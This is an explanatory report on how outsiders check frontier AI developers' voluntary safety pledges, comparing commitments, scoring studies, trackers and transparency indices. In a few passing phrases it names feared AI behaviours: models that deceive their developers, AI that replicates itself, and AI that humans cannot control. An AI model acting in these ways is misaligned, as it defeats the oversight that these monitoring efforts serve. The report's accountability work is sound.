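# Monitoring frontier AI releases through voluntary commitments, public model databases and independent tracking

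## What developers have promised and what an outsider would have to check

Monitoring frontier AI releases means finding out, from outside the companies, which powerful AI models exist and whether their developers have kept their promises about them. Since 2023 the largest developers have promised governments and the public that they will test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect the models from theft and, in the worst cases, withhold a model. These commitments are voluntary, meaning no law required the companies to make them, and most came with no one assigned to check compliance. That work therefore falls mainly to researchers, non-profits and journalists, who use whatever evidence they can get.

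### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The UK government's definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, a model can be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by winter without having changed. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes some narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

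A developer that releases such a model usually publishes a system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's properties, testing and safeguards. The developer writes the card, picks most of the tests and decides what to leave out.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), most frameworks set a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company tests for that ability, typically before release and at intervals during training and afterwards. As results approach the threshold, the company must strengthen safeguards on use and tighten security around the model's weights (the learned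 numbers needed to run a copy). If those measures fall short, many frameworks require a halt.

Developers often use a staged release, giving the model to selected users first and to the public later or never. Internal deployment is the company's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run experiments, whether or not anyone else gets it. Unlike a public launch, internal deployment can go on for months with no outward sign. Thieves can also steal a model that has never been released.

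### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise what the sixteen companies took on:

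1. Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) by staff and outsiders, on risks that include weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action.
2. Sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies and with governments.
3. Protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Rewarding outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
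5. Developing watermarks or other ways to trace AI-generated content.
6. Reporting publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests.
7. Researching risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Using AI on major social problems, and helping students, workers and citizens to adapt to it.

The commitments covered fewer models than the list suggests. Where commitments in the July text mentioned particular models, they applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that this excluded every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the leaders could also launch a new flagship model that stayed below the frontier without having to test it.

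In September the White House changed the point of comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A trailing company's new flagship now counted, because it only had to beat that company's own previous best. But the July text gave released models as its examples of the frontier, while the September text refers to models *produced*. Under a literal reading, a company that keeps its strongest model in-house could release a somewhat weaker one without the commitments applying to it. Neither version includes a way to measure "more powerful", so an outsider would have to argue case by case that a new model meets that description.

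The commitments have no fixed end date. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies say they intend to keep them in force until regulations covering substantially the same issues take effect. The commitments also have no monitoring clause. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Wang and colleagues call the lack of a monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. They add that only the sixth commitment requires a company to make information about its conduct public, so a company could fully keep the other seven without producing any evidence that an outsider could find.

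### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the next large pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with sixteen companies, this time including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government summarised the central promise as not developing or deploying models at all if the companies cannot sufficiently mitigate the risks. This goes further than the White House commitments, which were mostly about things to do around a release.

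It provides for outside scrutiny by committing each company to accountable governance and to public transparency about its approach to safety, which makes the companies themselves responsible for informing the public. More concretely, the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

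A published framework may not include a promise to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The four without a development clause were those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Seoul's summary wording, "develop or deploy", therefore overstates what a monitor can hold some companies to under their own policies. The frameworks also differ in scope. Anthropic's at the time covered weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research, while Cohere's concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

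All twelve frameworks provide for accountability through internal oversight, outside oversight or both. METR describes these provisions as intentions. All twelve also let the company revise the framework, so a monitor has to keep the old versions and record which one applied on the day a model was released.

### The Dumfries House Principles of 2026

The most recent pledge is the loosest. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports that King Charles III gathered around 60 people from the technology industry at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs transatlantic discussions, then held confidential talks on a text and published ten principles at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December.

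Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. They cover AI as an engine of human progress, prudence at the frontier, service to people and the environment, accountable power, human accountability where the stakes are ultimate, application to the physical world as well as the digital one, AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education. Practical implications follow each heading. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human over the most consequential decisions in health or justice, and developers should test rigorously before deployment. The drafters looked to future agreement between countries on red lines, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or replicates itself.

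It is unclear who has promised any of this. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* relies on the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company formally signed, and that royal sources cited the companies' help with the drafting and their presence at the reception as signs of voluntary support. The best evidence of the three is the publisher's own account, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), which mentions only "participants" from the companies. That wording fits better with no company having signed. Attendance is weaker evidence of a commitment than a signature. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended the September meeting but, according to Freedom Bunker, argued there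 that safe deployment is each company's own responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause.

The principles apply to AI in general, with no capability threshold. No body checks whether companies follow them, as Thesis9 notes, and companies have no duty to report. The Ditchley Foundation said it aimed to set out values and limits for judging choices about AI, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

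### What a monitor may want to know

Put these pledges side by side and an outsider could be trying to establish any of three facts about a company.

The most basic facts to check are whether a model exists and whether anyone outside the company can use it. Other checks depend on these, because an outsider can't notice that a test or document is missing for a model they don't know about. Checking is easy after a public launch, harder during a staged release, since the selected users may have agreed to keep quiet, and can be close to impossible when a model is deployed internally. The scope clauses add another difficulty, because deciding whether a new model beats "the most advanced model produced by the company" requires knowing what the company had already produced.

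An outsider would also have to check whether the promised tests and documents came with the model. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, summarised the first White House promise as internal and external security testing before release, so the timing of the tests matters. An outsider can compare the launch date with the date of the system card, and can see whether the card covers the risks that the company promised to test for. These checks are routine, but the card alone can't show whether the tests were any good or whether it describes the results fairly.

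Promises to delay, limit or stop something are the hardest for an outsider to check. Meta's framework, in the version that METR quotes, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if Meta cannot mitigate the risk. If Meta kept that promise, outsiders would see no release. They would also see no release if the model disappointed its makers, if the launch slipped for commercial reasons, or if there had never been a model. They might see the same thing if Meta broke the promise by continuing to train the model in private.

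### What makes a pledge checkable

This difficulty comes partly from outside circumstances and partly from how the commitments are written. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion. That recommendation can be split into five parts. A pledge is checkable to the extent that it states who must act, what they must do, what triggers the duty, when it is due, and what evidence would show whether it was met.

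Developers' promises range from general support for safety work to specific conditions on deployment. In the seventh White House commitment, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research", protecting privacy and children, and managing risks proactively. In Version 2 of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy models that reach its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized".

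| Part | White House, seventh commitment | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each company that joined | OpenAI |
| Act | "Empowering", "advancing", "protecting" | Withhold deployment |
| Trigger | None | The model reaches the High threshold |
| Deadline | None | Safeguards must come before deployment |
| Proof | None | None in the clause |

It is hard to imagine a company breaking the White House clause. A company could halve its safety team and still cite a privacy paper from the same year to show compliance. It could also comply by carrying on exactly as it had before 2023, in which case the pledge changed nothing. Wang and colleagues had to turn the clause into their own yes-or-no questions before they could grade companies on it.

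OpenAI's clause is much easier to check, partly because its trigger is defined. For biology and chemistry, High means that a model can give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI declared a model High and then launched it without describing any safeguards, an outsider could use public documents to make a strong case that OpenAI had breached the clause.

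The clause is weaker where it depends on judgement, because OpenAI both runs the evaluations that decide whether a model is High and decides what counts as "sufficiently". An outsider who suspects that the company has underrated a model can test the released version, but its safeguards may hide the ability in question. So although this clause is one of the more precise ones available, an outsider can check the company's consistency more easily than how dangerous the model is.

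Small wording choices matter a great deal in these texts. xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI would keep its word even if it used none of them. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) includes a Dumfries House line that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", with no indication of the proportions. Dates, by contrast, are easy to add, and the White House accord of September 2026 now has deadlines for its commitments, the earliest on 31 December.

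Loose wording is partly justified. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures leave companies free to try different approaches, and security is a fair reason not to publish exactly how a company guards its weights. These reasons support flexibility about method and showing some proof to a trusted party instead of the public, but they don't justify leaving out who will act or what they will do.

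### Verification, enforcement and the available evidence

Verification means establishing from evidence whether a company kept a promise. Enforcement means imposing consequences for breaking it that are serious enough to change behaviour. People often treat the two as the same, which causes much of the confusion about voluntary pledges. An outsider might prove that a company launched a model without the tests it had promised, and the company might still face no consequences. A government might also threaten heavy penalties and never learn of a breach.

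Supporters of voluntary pledges hope that publicity will hold companies to them. Thesis9 argues that the Dumfries House Principles give campaigners, journalists and regulators something concrete to quote back at a company that falls short. That is plausible, but it works only if somebody can show that the company fell short, and if customers, investors, staff or officials then care enough to act. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

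Outsiders can check a developer's promises against several kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in how much the developer controls them. System cards, safety frameworks and company blog posts are the easiest to collect, but the developer writes all of them. Public model databases record facts such as a model's developer, release date and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), drawn partly from company statements and partly from estimates. Anyone with access to a released model can test it without relying on the developer to vouch for the result. Observers can also watch data centres being built, though they learn little from this about the models inside. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety work, can see much more when the developer gives them access, but the developer largely sets the terms.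 Leaks and investigative reporting sometimes uncover information that none of the other sources provide, but they are unpredictable and often hard to confirm.

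## Checking pledges against what companies publish

The easiest way to check a pledge is to compare what the company has published with what it promised. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that joined the White House commitments this way. They also published a reason for every score, so anyone can redo the scoring, which is worthwhile in a few cases.

### From a promise to a score

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about one phrase in the White House text. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, for 480 scores in total. A company scored 1 if the researchers found public documents in which it showed that it had done what the phrase describes, and 0 if they found nothing or too little. They excluded leaks, press reports, outside analysis and anything published after 31 December 2024.

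To find the documents, the researchers first went through each company's blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies by hand. They then used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search engine, for anything each company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic and Phi-4 for Microsoft. Two of the four authors separately scored every company-indicator pair, giving a source and a quotation for each score. All four then discussed the disagreements.

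Take one clause from the third commitment, on protecting model weights. The companies promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Under the researchers' criterion, a company must show that only staff who need the weights for their role can reach them. The restriction must also be specific to weights, so a rule about data or code doesn't count. Here is what that criterion produced:

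| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A service that manages internal access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
| Microsoft | Identity and access controls on its AI technology, with logs of access requests | 1 |
| Google | Access controls that let in only necessary personnel, for business purposes | 1 |
| Palantir | Nothing; point given because it does not appear to develop frontier models | 1 |
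| Anthropic | Access management tools, with no specific mention of weights | 0 |
| Cohere | Limits on access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools | 0 |
| Inflection | Limits on access to data and code | 0 |
| The other nine | No sufficient evidence | 0 |

OpenAI's 1 and Inflection's 0 follow from the criterion. The points for Google and Microsoft are harder to defend, because the reasons given for them don't mention weights either, and Anthropic lost its point for that omission. Perhaps the scorers reasonably took "AI technology" to include the weights. A stricter reader could take away two points here and a more generous one could add one, even though this is one of the more precise clauses in the text.

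### The results, and the points companies got for nothing

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). The mean was about 53%, though different versions and passages of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%. The table below totals each company's points from the researchers' score sheets. The last column counts points the researchers gave because they judged that a promise didn't apply.

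| Company | Joined | Points out of 30 | Of which by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 0 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 4 |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 0 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 0 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 1 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 4 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 4 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 4 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 7 |
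| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 4 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 0 |

The July 2023 signatories did much better than the September group, with means of 69.0% and 44.6% in the conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper. Extra time is a poor explanation for the gap, since the groups joined only two months apart and both had at least fifteen months before the cut-off. Apple, which joined a year later, had only five. The researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business.

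Six of the seven July companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, and those six average 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored no better than the weakest September company. This suggests that the gap is between six large developers and everyone else. The rubric creates a little of it, because Forum membership alone earned two points for sharing information. Those points equal 6.7 percentage points, out of a gap of about 34 between members and non-members.

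Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%, but 32 of its 59 points went to eight companies whose flagship models produced no audio or images. The researchers gave each of these companies the full four points by default because it had nothing to watermark. They disclose this and point out that the companies whose models did produce audio or images still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. But the default points distort the companies' totals, since four points is as many as Apple received across all the commitments. If all 36 default points in the table were counted as "not applicable", the overall share of points earned would fall from 53% to 49%, and Inflection and Scale AI would each drop from 37% to 27%.

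The default points also explain a contradiction about model-weight security, the worst-kept commitment. The paper gives its average as 17% in some places and 22.9% in others, and the difference comes from Palantir. Each of the companies could earn three points, 48 in all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight. The score sheets also give Palantir all three of its points by default, which makes 11 of 48, or 22.9%. The text instead lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero, which leaves 8 of 48, or 17%. The published tables support the higher figure, but the lower one is better to quote because it counts only points that a company earned by showing something. The researchers also applied the default unevenly. They scored Scale AI on a system too (its Donovan platform), but gave it three zeros on the same questions.

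The totals also depend on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven of the thirty and bug bounties have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If every commitment is weighted equally, the mean falls to 49% and OpenAI's score rises to 85%.

### How far the two scorers agreed

Before any discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by chance, so a fair test has to correct for that.

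The researchers don't report how often each scorer said yes. Suppose both did so about 53% of the time, in line with the final scores. By chance alone they would both say yes on about 28% of the pairs and both say no on about 22%, so they would agree on roughly half. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the scorers filled:

(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

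This estimate depends on the assumed 53%. By the usual convention, 0.51 is moderate agreement, and "substantial" agreement starts at about 0.6.

The 117 disagreements matter little for the broad picture. Spread evenly, they would come to about seven per company. If the final decisions on those seven were all wrongly against Apple and all wrongly in favour of OpenAI, correcting them would give Apple 11 points and OpenAI 18, still a wide gap. But the disagreements could change the order at the top, because the four leaders are one point apart. The longer version of the paper is also inconsistent about that order. Its text gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 83.3% each, while its score table gives Anthropic 80% and Microsoft 73%.

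The final scores are probably more consistent than the first ones, since the researchers tightened their criteria as they found disagreements. But they say that vague wording in the commitments was a core source of those disagreements, and the tighter criteria still depend on how the researchers interpreted that wording. Google got its point for reporting limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers didn't count it because its description covered what AI can do and left out its nature, limitations and impact. Both decisions are defensible, but a different team could easily have reversed them.

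### Not done or not disclosed

A bigger problem than scorer disagreement is that a zero can mean either that a company has no programme or that it hasn't clearly described one in public. Google, for example, got a 0 on the indicator for catching employees who try to steal model weights. It would have got the same score if it ran an excellent programme but had never written about it. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also got zeros, even though, according to the score sheets, all three provide insider-threat detection or related services to customers. They may well use something similar on their own AI systems, but they hadn't clearly said so.

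Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but defend their choice. They argue that the pledges were public and prominent, and the companies say they support transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them on what they have made public. They also consider it fair to use only the companies' own disclosures, because each company then controls its own score. Finally, at least one company met every one of the weight-protection indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves. This last argument is quite strong. Anthropic earned its insider-threat point because its safety framework indicated that it had an insider-threat programme, and disclosing that is of almost no use to an attacker.

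The defence works if the scores are meant to measure how much the public can know. It doesn't settle whether companies "make good" on their commitments, which is the question in the paper's title. Answering that requires interpreting a score of zero differently depending on whether secrecy could plausibly explain it.

The public reporting commitment was a promise to publish, so a missing document is itself evidence that a company broke it. Companies earned 72 of the 112 points available for public reporting, or 64%. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell the product. Only five of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the criterion, which required tests for severe risks such as help with weapons. Only five published results from adversarial testing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described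 doing such tests but didn't publish the results, although the White House text commits companies to publishing "the results of adversarial testing". These gaps are the study's best evidence of non-compliance, but they aren't conclusive, because some of the models may fall outside the commitments' scope and companies had to publish dangerous-capability tests only as far as that was responsible.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are a similar case. A bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports, so the eight companies that scored no points probably had no working programme that covered their AI systems. Cohere may be an exception, because it had an invitation-only scheme but disclosed too little about it to earn a point. But the rubric is stricter than the pledge. The White House text lets a company either set up a bounty for its AI systems or add them to an existing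 one. The researchers made these two separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta, which took the second route, got half marks for what looks like full compliance. The published average is 34%, but it would be 50% if either route earned full marks.

Zero scores are least informative for weight security, so the study's most quoted finding, the 17%, is good evidence that companies disclose little about how they protect their models but weak evidence about how well they protect them. Information sharing with governments is nearly as opaque. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on it, because they announced agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The researchers accept that companies may not be free to reveal what else they share.

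A score of 1 is also ambiguous. It means that the company's statements were sufficient, but the researchers could not verify them. They gave credit for a good step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. All sixteen companies got a point for belonging to the same consortium convened by the US government, so that point doesn't help an outsider distinguish between them.

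Another way to check pledges is to ask the companies. Wang and colleagues describe how MIT Technology Review did so a year after the first pledges and got answers from six of the seven original signatories, all but Inflection. The answers gave a broadly similar picture, with more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting. But companies judge their own compliance generously. Meta, for instance, counted publishing material about its models as fulfilling its promise to share information. The researchers rejected this because the promise concerns information that is not already public.

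### Checking the Seoul pledge

The Seoul commitments avoid much of this trouble because they require companies to publish a specific document by a set date. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) required the promised safety frameworks to focus on severe risks and set the deadline as the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A company that had not published a framework by then had missed the deadline, regardless of what it was doing in private.

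Days later, on 19 February, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog for AI companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which rates each signatory. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". This appears to mean that each of these companies missed at least one component, which could be true even of a company that had published a fairly serious policy. The Midas Project also credited many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing specific risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

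METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records only whether a framework exists. In early 2025, it listed eleven published policies and seven signatories with none. The two trackers are most useful together, because a single verdict of "fell short" hides different kinds of failure. The Midas Project's announcement lists Mistral AI, Meta and xAI as having fallen short, but on METR's list at the time, Mistral AI had published nothing, xAI had a draft and Meta had a finished framework.

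METR's question leaves scorers little room to disagree, but they still have to decide what counts as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, and METR set both apart from the eleven. That seems right for IBM, which had no framework for severe risks. The question also doesn't distinguish a rigorous framework from a hollow one, and METR warns that listing a policy doesn't endorse its substance.

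A list like this is easy to repeat, so it can show whether late companies catch up. By December 2025, Nvidia was the only company added to METR's original eleven.

### Asking every company the same questions

The Hiroshima reporting framework uses a questionnaire to try to get round the problem of companies' silence. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. They then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor who followed it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the resulting questionnaire, which opened in February 2025 and covers the code's eleven actions, in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The OECD publishes the companies' answers.

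This is close to the regular transparency report that Wang and colleagues recommend, and it makes a zero easier to interpret. Two vague sentences in answer to a direct question about incident reporting are more informative than the absence of a blog post that nobody asked the company to write. Readers can also compare companies question by question without searching through hundreds of documents.

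The weakness of this reporting is that the company is still the only source for its answers. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and to report at least once every twelve months. An attestation might make a company's lawyers read the draft more carefully, but it provides much less assurance than an audit. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that appearing on its website as a participant is neither an endorsement nor a certification. There is also no pass mark, so a monitor who wants to know whether a company follows the code has to grade the answers, and then faces the same problems of vague criteria and disagreeing scorers.

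Participation is voluntary too. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed submissions from 20 for the OECD, which now counts 25 in the first round. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. OECD (2026) lists more than fifty organisations that have pledged to complete the new version, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI.

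Most of the organizations on that list are not frontier developers, and they include a railway operator, a fashion retailer and a school. Broad participation suits the OECD's aim of spreading good practice, especially among small firms, but it means the number of reports is a poor measure of how well the framework covers the models that governments worry about most. Anthropic, which had pledged to take part in the first cycle, is not on the launch list for version 2.0. It could still submit a report, since the OECD accepts them on a rolling basis, and reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 go into the next review.

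## Indices that grade companies repeatedly

It takes at least two reviews to tell whether a company is becoming more open or whether it reacts to a bad score. A second review also makes some scores of zero easier to interpret. If a company names its cloud provider one year and declines to the next, a long-standing policy of secrecy can't explain the omission, since the company had already decided the fact was safe to publish.

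Two indices have run long enough for this kind of comparison. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an academic project that started in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a twice-yearly report card from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Stanford index counts disclosures, while the institute asks experts to judge how responsibly companies behave.

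### One hundred questions about disclosure

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products can run on, so the category is wider than frontier models. The index team asks 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model and gives a point for each adequate disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions on what went into the model, such as data, training compute and money; 30 on the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 on what happens afterwards, such as usage, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

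Some of these questions closely match companies' pledges. One is whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only four of the thirteen companies earned that point: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Others cover water use or the organisation chart, so the total score is a poor guide to whether companies keep their safety promises. OpenAI scored only 35 overall but earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% of those on safeguards built into the model. About half the points it missed were for the resources behind the model, on which it disclosed almost nothing.

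The team works with the companies it scores. In 2025 it asked 23 companies to fill in a report, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six more from public documents. Two team members then separately scored each of the 1,300 company-question pairs and agreed on 89.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.75 if both members gave points about 31% of the time, as the draft scores suggest. It is about 0.51 for the study of the White House commitments. The higher agreement is probably due largely to the notes and sample answer that accompany each question.

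Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by 9.7 points.

To test how well people search for documents, the team also ran an AI agent on the six companies that had not written reports and compared the agent's findings with its own. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed on 13 questions per company, and the people found material that the agent had missed on eight. So in a study based on document searches, a company may score zero because it did not do something, because it did not disclose it, or because it published the information and nobody found it.

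### Why the averages don't show a simple decline

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. The three figures measure different things, so they don't show a brief improvement followed by a collapse.

The first two editions used the same questions, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, up from ten in 2023. In 2023 the team searched for public information, while in 2024 it had companies submit reports, which could include facts they had not published before.

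For 2025 the team wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 older ones and left nine unchanged, for a total of 100. Many of the changes made points harder to earn. On the old capabilities question, a company could earn credit for a description as broad as "text generation", while the new one required a list of the capabilities that the company had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Stanford University (2025) advises readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the averages.

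The companies graded also changed. The table below covers the nine that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, with scores and changes from Wan and colleagues. It gives a range for AI21 Labs because Stanford CRFM says only that the company's score fell by less than ten points in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 |
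| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all nine | – | about 55 | 49 |
| Average of the six scored every year | 36 | about 53 | 43 |

These nine companies fell by about six points on average, about a third of the headline drop of 17. The rest came from changes in which companies the index covered. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged more than 60, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

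The six companies with three years of scores scored higher as a group in 2025 than in 2023, even though many of the questions had become stricter. But the whole rise came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which both started from very low scores. Among the other four, Anthropic gained ten points and Google one, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. A few companies became much more open and several of the best known became less so, which makes it too simple to say that the index shows the industry becoming less transparent.

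Who wrote the report also affects the score. In 2025, reports that companies wrote averaged 54 points, and those that the team wrote averaged 25. Companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive, so Wan and colleagues looked at six questions whose evidence is public by nature, such as whether the model's weights are open. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these questions, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much narrower than the gap in overall scores, which suggests that writing a report itself raises the score. Mistral wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so its 37-point fall probably overstates how much its openness changed.

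Withdrawn disclosures are better evidence of a decline because the new questions and newly added companies can't explain them. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but didn't name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute and energy use. Meta had given the type and number of chips it used (16,000 Nvidia A100s), but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and published no technical report. In each case the flagship model had changed between editions, so the company might argue that the newer model's details were more sensitive. Even so, disclosing details about one model doesn't commit a company to disclosing them about the next.

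The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, but no 2026 edition of the index appears to have followed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a panel instead of a points system. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence included system cards, research papers, safety test results, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside specialists in AI research and governance then graded the companies, although not every reviewer graded every domain.

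Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain, from A+ (worth 4.3) down to F (worth 0), and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight to get the overall grade. Anthropic received a C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for its safety framework, D+ for existential safety (preparing for AI that humans might not be able to control), B for governance and B+ for information sharing. Its overall score was 2.66, a C+.

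| Company | Grade | Score | Previous grade (Winter 2025) | Answered the survey | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No | 26 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No | 14 |
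| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No | 32 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No | 18 |

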